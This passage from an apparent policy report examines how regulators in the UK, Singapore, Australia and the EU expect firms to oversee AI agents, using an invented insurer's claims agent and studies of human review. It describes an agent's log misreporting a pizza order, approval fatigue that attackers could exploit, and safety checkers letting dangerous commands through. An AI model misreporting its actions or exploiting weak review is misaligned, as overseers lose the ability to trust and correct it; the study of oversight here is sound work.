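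Both regulators thought the most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, so the firm could hardly argue that it was impractical or too expensive. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set limit. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and did not review it again until after the incident.

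Citigroup also had an earlier warning that its alerts could fail silently. In January 2021 it switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled several other controls, including the one that detected duplicate orders. In May an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour, but Citigroup's own monitoring staff did not, because the disabled control could not trigger an alert. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

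The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA judged the firm more harshly because a 2018 report had already called for better controls on algorithmic trading. By analogy, an insurer that ignored the FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor AI practice could expect the regulator to cite them.

The Knight and Citigroup decisions are all against firms, so they do not establish what any particular manager should have done. But a regulator judging a manager could reasonably ask about the same controls.

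### What the trading rules require

The main European rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. They apply to investment firms whose software decides order details such as price, timing or size with little or no human involvement.

A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, to make sure that it does not behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its release and every substantial update. The firm must also record each material change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Under these rules, somebody at Knight would have had to authorise the new code, but that person might still not have checked that it was installed on every server.

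Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must set limits on, among other things, the value and number of its orders and the number of markets it can use. Automatic controls must then block orders of unusual price, value or volume. After a set number of repeated trades, a separate control must switch the system off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm may let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, the trader dismissed more than 600 soft warnings without anyone else's agreement.

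RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff to monitor it in real time while it is trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The people who receive them must respond in good time, have the skills to follow them up, and have enough authority to challenge the traders.

The firm needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. It must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and have another way to manage the positions left behind.

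Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, its controls and how it approves changes. It must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.

RTS 6 does not require a firm to explain why an algorithm placed a particular order. Compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, as long as they are in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details. But according to the preamble, the yearly assessment should give the firm a full understanding of its algorithms and their risks, whether it built or bought them. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for compliance and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply.

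The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined whether a sample of firms that trade with their own money were following these rules. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists the weaknesses the FCA found, including outdated documents, inconsistent testing records and uncertainty about who was responsible for which control. The review created no new obligations, according to Katten's *FCA findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*, and it found that firms' self-assessments had improved since 2018.

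In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance for the national regulators that enforce the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The guidance covers limits on orders, governance, testing and outsourcing, and also touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that the guidance is not binding and that RTS 6 never mentions AI, but says ESMA expects firms to consider how AI affects their algorithms in the yearly assessment. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reads the guidance as applying principles of governance, "explainability" and control to AI. Firms that trade with AI may therefore have to explain more about their systems than the text of RTS 6 suggests, although this falls well short of a duty to explain every order.

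### Payments are easier to limit than refusals

The water-damage agent's payments resemble trades, so the trading controls suit them well. The insurer can cap each payment, block duplicates and stop the agent automatically if it makes too many payments in an hour. Citigroup's experience suggests that it should also cap the total. An agent with a limit of £5,000 per payment could still pay out £5 million in a thousand payments.

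Refusals are much harder to control with numbers. Suppose the agent decides 200 claims a day and correctly refuses about 30 of them. Three hundred wrong refusals over four months is only about 2.5 extra refusals a day. Even if the agent made no mistakes, the daily number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 5

A daily alarm would be useless because the extra refusals would be too few to stand out from that variation. Over 30 days, the agent would make about 75 extra refusals on top of an expected 900, with a standard deviation of about 28, so a monthly comparison would probably reveal the problem. But by then about 75 customers would have been wrongly refused, and no one could tell from the total which ones. Real figures would be harder to interpret because storms and new policies also change the refusal rate.

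Trading firms also get feedback from outside. Citigroup's trader saw the wrong position on a screen within minutes, and an exchange noticed the runaway algorithm in 2021. The claims manager gets no such feedback when customers accept wrong refusals.

Open-ended work is harder still to oversee. An insurer might ask an agent to resolve a complaint, which could involve reading the file, writing to a plumber and negotiating with the customer. The agent could stay within every numerical limit, sending one email and spending nothing, and still tell the customer something false about the policy. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in, but there is no similar numerical check for whether an agent has resolved a complaint well.

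The insurer can get some of the certainty that trading limits provide by narrowing the agent's task, for example by letting it send only letters that staff have approved, but this makes the agent less useful.

The rule about updates is also harder to apply here. RTS 6 requires further testing after a substantial change, and lets a firm review smaller changes less deeply. A trading firm often writes its own code and can read what it has changed, though Citigroup still disabled several controls while removing what it thought was a duplicate. The claims manager has no such code to read. The safest way to find out whether an update is substantial is to run the same set of old claims through both versions and compare the decisions. Since the supplier updates the model every week, the insurer would need to automate most of this testing, and a yearly assessment would come far too late.

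A stop function is useful for a claims agent, but it only prevents further decisions. The insurer would still have to find the customers whose claims the agent had wrongly refused, and would need enough handlers to take over the new claims. If the insurer has dismissed most of its handlers, the manager may hesitate to stop the agent.

These differences also weaken the argument that deployers don't need explanations because trading firms manage without them. A trading firm can often catch a mistaken trade without knowing why the algorithm made it, because the trade's size, price or frequency is unusual. A mistaken refusal looks like a correct one until somebody reads the file. The insurer therefore needs people to check refusals against the original documents, though it may not need to know the model's reasons.

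The claims manager has more time than a trading firm. Prices move in seconds, so holding every order for human review would defeat the purpose of most trading algorithms, but a refusal letter can usually wait a day. The insurer could hold each day's refusals overnight, have handlers check a sample in the morning, and keep back the whole batch if they find a pattern of mistakes. If the agent sent its refusals immediately, a regulator could fairly ask the manager why they couldn't wait.

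## What do regulators now expect of firms that run AI agents?

When something goes wrong at a trading firm, an alert must appear within five seconds. The claims manager has no such deadline for a wrongful refusal, and the FCA does not plan to set one. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that in December 2025 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, again ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months". He said the FCA would step in only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with".

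That should reassure a manager who finds an agent's mistakes and corrects them. But Rathi was describing when the FCA intends to act, and the legal test has not changed. Four months of refusals that nobody read could also count as a failure that was "not dealt with".

### The request from Parliament

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as intended, such as the claims manager's January test on two thousand old claims.

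Firms had some sympathy with the request. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article carried by LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied in new and untested situations.

The FCA chose to set out its expectations through examples of good and poor practice. In May it reopened its "AI Input Zone", a consultation platform, and asked for views on what "good" looks like, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Firms that supervise their AI badly may describe their own habits as good. But the FCA also drew on its supervisory work, so it could label a common practice as poor, as Learned Hand did with tugs that carried no radio.

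### What the Mills Review recommended

Sheldon Mills published *The Mills Review*, written for the FCA's board, in July 2026, after the Committee's request and before the FCA's answer. Firms told him they were content to keep the Senior Managers Regime, but that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make them more confident about adopting autonomous AI. Firms have an interest in asking for guidance, because it protects managers who follow it, but Mills himself also warned that the regime could come under strain without it.

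One of Mills's seven recommendations is that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and clarify how its rules on accountability, governance and consumer protection apply to them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the regime itself to stay the same and clarification to follow. Mills's recommendations are advice to the FCA, so a firm cannot breach them.

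Several other passages in the Review are more useful to the claims manager. Freshfields (2026) highlights Mills's call for firms to shift from checking a model at deployment to monitoring it live for drift, declining performance and unusual results. This partly answers the question he had asked in January about models that update weekly. The manager would still need the January test, but would also need a way to notice in February that the agent had begun to refuse different claims.

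Mills also suggests how to divide work between people and machines, although he was writing about cyber security. Firms will need to know which decisions they can automate, which need human approval, and which need "active human judgement" because of their effect on operations or customers. At the invented insurer, the agent might pay small claims alone but wait for a handler to approve large payments. For disputed refusals, a handler would decide from the original documents, without starting from the agent's answer.

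Mills envisages consumers giving the agents that act for them limited authority in advance, which they can withdraw. He wants a record of what each agent had authority to do, what it did and what resulted. An insurer could reasonably hold its own agents to the same standard. If the record shows only that an agent refused a claim, nobody can tell whether the agent had authority to refuse it.

A firm can map which suppliers' models and cloud services it depends on, decide how long it can tolerate losing them, and rehearse a failure. It can do little alone about an outage that hits every insurer using the same model. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets regulators directly oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. Designation would not relieve the insurer of its own responsibilities, so the claims manager would still need enough handlers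 to keep paying claims if the model went down during a storm.

### The October paper

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026. They come from its contact with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI products with the regulator's help. According to LawFuel, the paper focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, on governance and accountability, and on operational resilience.

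The FCA found that governance was lagging behind deployment. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among its findings. The trade magazine Insurance Post reported a further risk, "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*).

The invented insurer has all these faults: nobody was clearly responsible for the agent, nobody was reading the refusals, and the manager had only the supplier's word that its updates were harmless. Since October, the manager can no longer use the excuse that the FCA has yet to publish a detailed paper on firms' use of AI.

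Problems with suppliers are the hardest to correct. In April the FCA released the results of its 2025 work with around 140 firms on cyber and technology risks. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. A small insurer has little power to make a large developer open its records, but it can test the product on its own insurance claims, ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates, or buy from another supplier. A regulator could fairly ask whether the insurer had taken any of these steps.

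Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies. Lawyers who sell regulatory advice have a reason to predict a crackdown. Still, if the failings are that common, the manager cannot rely much on having done what other firms do.

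### The November page on agents

On 24 November the FCA added a page specifically about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that the technology could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

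*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the fullest account. The FCA confirms that the firm and its senior managers stay responsible, and it expects the firm to show that it understands how much autonomy a system has, what risks the system creates, and which controls would manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations".

For payments, "real time" clearly means that the insurer can set its payment system to reject a duplicate before any money leaves. For refusals, the expectation makes most sense as a requirement to act before the customer suffers harm, though this reading is an inference. Holding each day's letters overnight for checking might be enough. Stress could come from a winter storm that brings in ten times the usual number of claims, many with hurried reports and poor photographs, just when the handlers who check the agent's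 work are busiest. A test on two thousand claims from an ordinary month would be weak evidence of how either the agent or the handlers would cope.

The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA had already described similar limits after asking firms how they use the most capable AI models for cyber defence. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, lists restrictions on what the models may do, a person's sign-off before riskier actions, and barriers around sensitive systems and data. Some of those firms began with narrow deployments to test whether they were ready for more, and the firms reported that human oversight remained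 critical.

The November page also covers customers who use agents of their own, which the earlier sections of the law hardly address. A policyholder's agent could photograph the damage, file the claim, negotiate with the insurer's agent and accept a settlement while the policyholder is at work. The FCA expects firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities that would create. The claims manager would have to answer these questions before the first such claim arrives, because two agents could agree a binding settlement in seconds.

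The FCA also warns technology providers that they may need authorisation if their agents give financial advice, arrange credit or make payments, whatever the companies call themselves. A supplier of claims software might therefore need to check whether it needs authorisation, and the insurer should ask whether it has done so. The FCA plans to update the page regularly and to keep assessing agentic products as they change, so a manager who read the page in November will need to check it again.

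### What the FCA would still have to prove

Neither publication creates a new rule. Under section 66A, the FCA must first show that the firm breached a binding requirement, and ignoring an example of good practice does not by itself breach one. The examples matter at the next stage, when the FCA must show that a competent manager would have done more.

Two sets of binding rules apply to the water-damage claims. The FCA's insurance conduct rules require an insurer to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject a claim unreasonably. The Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Three hundred wrongful refusals would probably breach both. The dispute would then be about whether the manager took reasonable steps. The FCA could use its October paper as evidence of what the manager should have known about monitoring, but only for conduct after 19 October,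 because the reasonable steps test rules out hindsight.

Managers may overlook a requirement in UK data protection law. When a firm makes a significant decision about somebody without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it, put their side and have a human intervene. Refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen is very likely significant, so the insurer's refusal letters should explain how to get a person to review the decision. Customers' challenges would also give the manager some of the independent evidence that the agent cannot supply. If handlers overturned half the refusals that customers challenged, the manager would have a strong reason to check the unchallenged ones.

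Banks have more to comply with. Addleshaw Goddard notes that AI is already covered by the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, and by the rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. Under SS1/23, banks should keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. The statement was written for banks, so it does not bind the insurer, but the insurer's claims manager could adopt both practices.

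### The complaint that the FCA has said too little

David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, says the October paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations". Investment Week quotes him in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an article about a gap in senior managers' accountability.

The Treasury Committee's wording helps to explain the complaint. It had asked for the level of assurance expected from senior managers as individuals, whereas examples of good and poor practice are mostly about firms. If the FCA praises a firm for sampling its agent's decisions, the claims manager learns that sampling is a good idea, but not whether a manager who left it out would be personally at fault, or how closely a manager must supervise the people doing it.

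The FCA arguably has good reason to leave them open. Sampling 50 refusals a week might be more than enough for an agent that settles claims for broken windows, but far too few for one that handles house fires. If the FCA fixed a number, some firms would check no more than that, and the number would be out of date after a few more updates. The statutory test also depends on the manager's role and the circumstances at the time, so the FCA could not promise in advance that any list of steps would always be enough.

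But the FCA could be more specific without setting numerical thresholds. It could take a few hypothetical cases, like Addleshaw Goddard's example of a tool that fails badly for 5% of customers, and say whether it would act against the manager and why. That would help managers more than another general statement that they are accountable.

Even a vague paper strengthens the regulator's position. Lawyers decided against prosecuting over RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO partly because no code or standard defined adequate checks. In an AI case, the FCA can now cite the paper. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* had predicted in July that the coming publication would set clearer benchmarks and that firms that had not started preparing would be behind.

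### Singapore writes for agents directly

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the country's digital industries, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, applies to every sector, and covers agents in more detail than a general statement of accountability can.

The framework asks an organisation to first decide whether a task suits an agent, and then to restrict the tools and data the agent can use. People must remain meaningfully accountable, which includes defining when the agent must stop for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The organisation should test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. It should also give users enough information and training to use the agent responsibly.

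The framework also notes that people come to trust a system that has usually been right and may then approve its actions without properly checking them. It advises organisations to check whether their human oversight is still effective. For the insurer, that would mean examining the handlers' reviews as well as the agent's decisions.

A wrongful refusal is hard to classify under the checkpoints. It may look reversible because the insurer can pay later, but a late payment does not undo the months a family has spent out of a flooded house, with money borrowed for repairs. A manager who classified refusals as reversible, and so exempt from approval, would need a reliable way to find the wrongful ones.

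Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems, rate each system by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and apply controls to match. Heavy reliance could therefore justify close supervision of even a simple system. The water-damage agent would rate highly on all three factors.

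MAS guidelines are not law, and an institution commits no offence by departing from them. But MAS can take a departure into account when it judges how risky the institution is, so the guidelines have more force than the voluntary framework.

### Australia relies on duties it already has

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, has had a binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, in effect since July 2025. It makes the board ultimately accountable for managing operational risk, including risks from important suppliers, and requires a firm to plan how it would keep critical operations running through a disruption. The standard is not about AI, but an Australian insurer that used a supplier's AI agent to process claims would have to treat the agent's failure as an operational risk. CPS 230 also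 treats claims processing as a critical operation for insurers unless the firm can justify otherwise.

ASIC, which also regulates the conduct of financial firms, examined the use of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms in its 2024 report, *Beware the gap*. Together they were using or developing 624 AI systems. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. ASIC worried that firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance, and the FCA found something similar in Britain two years later.

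ASIC's data came from the end of 2023, before most firms had agents, so its figures are a poor guide to practice today. Its legal point is less dated: financial licensees must provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and directors must act with care, whether or not they use AI. These duties and the Financial Accountability Regime put an Australian claims executive in much the same position as a British one. The Australian executive has a longer statutory list of subjects to cover, but can be no more certain how much to do on each.

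### What the EU asks of providers and deployers

The EU has gone furthest in writing binding rules for AI. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the three articles below would probably not cover the water-damage agent. They could cover an agent that assigned jobs to repair crews based on workers' individual behaviour.

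Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

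Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. A breach can cost a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

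These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The division of labour lets a deployer argue that it need not build any oversight of its own. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer only to follow the instructions and assign suitable people to oversee the system. If the provider supplied no way to see why the system had rejected an applicant, the deployer could blame the provider.

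Under the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, but the deployer has oversight duties too. Article 14 allows for oversight measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers real authority and support, and a lone employee with a thousand decisions to review each morning has neither the time nor the help to do it properly. A deployer can also become the provider under Article 25, for example by changing the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A health insurer that set up a general-purpose agent to price policies could therefore have both sets of duties.

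The Act also does not replace other tests of the deployer's conduct. A regulator applying a reasonable steps test could accept that a manager had no duty to design the agent's controls, but still ask why the manager bought an agent that nobody could oversee.

### California's case against a developer

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the same problem, but for a developer. The state alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and monitoring when developing and testing its models. It sued after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

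No court has ruled on these allegations. They matter to deployers because they concern what a company did while testing, before any customer was involved. An agent under test can do real damage if it has access to real systems, though most guidance treats testing as a precaution. If the claims manager's January trial had been connected to the live payment system, it would have needed limits and somebody watching it.

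A ruling for California would not bind a British regulator, and a leading developer has far more expertise and money than a home insurer, so the standard a court applied to OpenAI would be a poor measure of what the claims manager should have done. The ruling could still affect the manager indirectly if it led developers to publish more about how they test and monitor their models. The manager could then ask for more, and would find it harder to justify not asking.

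### Common ground and legal force

Authorities in Britain, Singapore, Australia and the EU use different methods but share several expectations. An organisation remains responsible for how it uses an AI system, even if somebody else built it. It has to understand what the system can do and match its controls to the risk. It also has to give people enough authority to intervene, and continue checking the system after launch. Most of these expectations come from guidance, though, and their legal force varies widely.

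| Source | Legal force | What it would mean for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| FCA claims rules and Consumer Duty | Binding on UK insurers | Handle claims fairly and avoid foreseeable harm, with or without AI |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Let people challenge significant automated decisions and reach a human |
| FCA's October paper and November page | Guidance on existing rules | Be able to show clear accountability, suitable controls, monitoring and checks on suppliers |
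| Treasury Committee and Mills Review | Recommendations to the authorities | No direct duty |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Restrict the agent, define approval points and check that oversight works |
| MAS's proposed AI guidelines | Not law, but relevant to supervision | Keep an inventory and match controls to each system's risk |
| APRA's CPS 230 | Binding on firms that APRA regulates | Manage suppliers and keep critical operations running |
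| ASIC's 2024 report | Findings about duties that are binding | Update governance as the use of AI grows |
| EU AI Act, articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding law, with the main start date postponed to December 2027 | For high-risk systems, assign capable overseers, monitor and keep logs |
| California's complaint against OpenAI | Allegations | No duty unless a court creates one |

None of the binding rules in the table sets how many of an agent's decisions a person must read. A regulator that wanted to fault the claims manager for reading too few would have to base its case on how many refusals the agent issued, how much a wrong refusal harmed the customer, and how many of the mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

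## Does having a person approve or watch the agent make oversight adequate?

Reviewers catch fewer of an agent's mistakes than most managers would guess, and how many they catch depends largely on how the manager arranges their work. The insurer could use people in four ways. It could require human approval before every action, or only before actions that look risky. It could also let the agent act while somebody watches and can step in, or have people check its decisions afterwards. Reviewers need time, information, competence and the power to stop the agent in all four cases, but in different forms.

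| Arrangement | Time | Information | Competence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough for every request, late in the day as well as early | The original documents | Able to do the task unaided | Can say no without a penalty for delay |
| Approving risky actions | Enough for the selected requests | The documents, and why the system selected this action | Able to judge unusual cases | Same as above |
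| Watching live | Enough warning to react | A display on which trouble is visible as it develops | Practised at taking over | A stop control that works before the harm spreads |
| Reviewing afterwards | Soon enough to put things right | The file as the agent received it | Able to redo the decision | Can reverse decisions and halt the agent |

Most deployers will run short of time first. The water-damage agent decides 200 claims a day, while a handler gets through about 20 files. Reassessing every decision would take ten handlers, which removes most of the reason for having the agent. Reassessing only the refusals, about 32 a day, would take one or two. If the insurer gives all 200 decisions to one handler, that person has a little over two minutes for each.

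### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. When users supervise it manually, it asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure could just mean that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

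Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic checker, a separate AI model that blocks harmful actions. The checker blocked 937 of them and missed only six that the testers caught. A firm that used both would therefore have stopped 943, hardly more than with the checker alone.

Anthropic was about to make this checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a practice environment, and developers protecting their own files might check requests more carefully. The low stakes don't explain why testers did worse as sessions went on, since the stakes didn't change. But the testers who had answered the most requests may have been hasty from the start.

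People catch more of an agent's errors when they know the work and spend longer on it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these errors. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

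The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, the claims manager should choose reviewers who know about leaks and policies over those who are good with software.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A failed check made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. They improved from 28% to 51% after seeing the results of their first three solutions, although practice may account for part of that.

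Oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, using an agent that works in a web browser. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza and some extras. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. The last study tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display.

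Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This is a form of automation bias, and another reason to give handlers the plumber's original report.

### Sending reviewers fewer decisions

If attention declines as requests pile up, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that every request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. In the model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. This policy has not been tried on human reviewers, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with it. A reviewer who refuses 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired would stop more of them by seeing a third while fresh than by seeing them all while tired.

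Many users have stopped reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, since they could otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for them to judge it. For example, it showed a command but not its effect on their files.

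According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Perplexity and Anthropic both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to tire reviewers on purpose, or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster could try to tire the insurer's reviewers by filing dozens of trivial claims before a false one.

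Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), and experienced users do so in over 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reprinting Anthropic's text). Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they need to. The experienced users' approach may be better supervision, but the study did not measure how many mistakes users caught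 or missed.

People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejections probably come from users changing their minds about what they wanted, but plans are also rarer than commands and easier to understand. The claims manager could therefore have a senior handler approve how the agent will treat a certain kind of leak before it decides fifty such claims.

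If a person sees only risky actions, oversight depends heavily on what counts as risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter can also leave out a whole category of harm. If the insurer referred only large payments to a handler, the handler would not see any refused claims. Anthropic's checker, which did much better than the testers, still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

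### Watching a system that rarely fails

Somebody who watches an agent live has no approval requests to answer, but must stay alert for a failure that may not come for weeks. Uber relied on this kind of monitoring when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Uber had also switched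 off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

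It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. Earlier research had found this among air traffic controllers and operators of simulated industrial plants. People get worse at noticing a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

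Uber did little to counter the problem. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, leaving the driver to both watch the road and record events on a tablet. After the crash, it restored the second person, added cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. Uber could hardly have called a second person impractical, since it had used one before the crew cut.

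A handler watching the claims agent's decisions on a screen would have an even duller job, and probably less time per decision. Paul Loftus, general counsel of the wealth manager St James's Place, argues that such systems work "at a pace no human oversight function can match" (Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong.

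### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with nobody else in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

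In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what it did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

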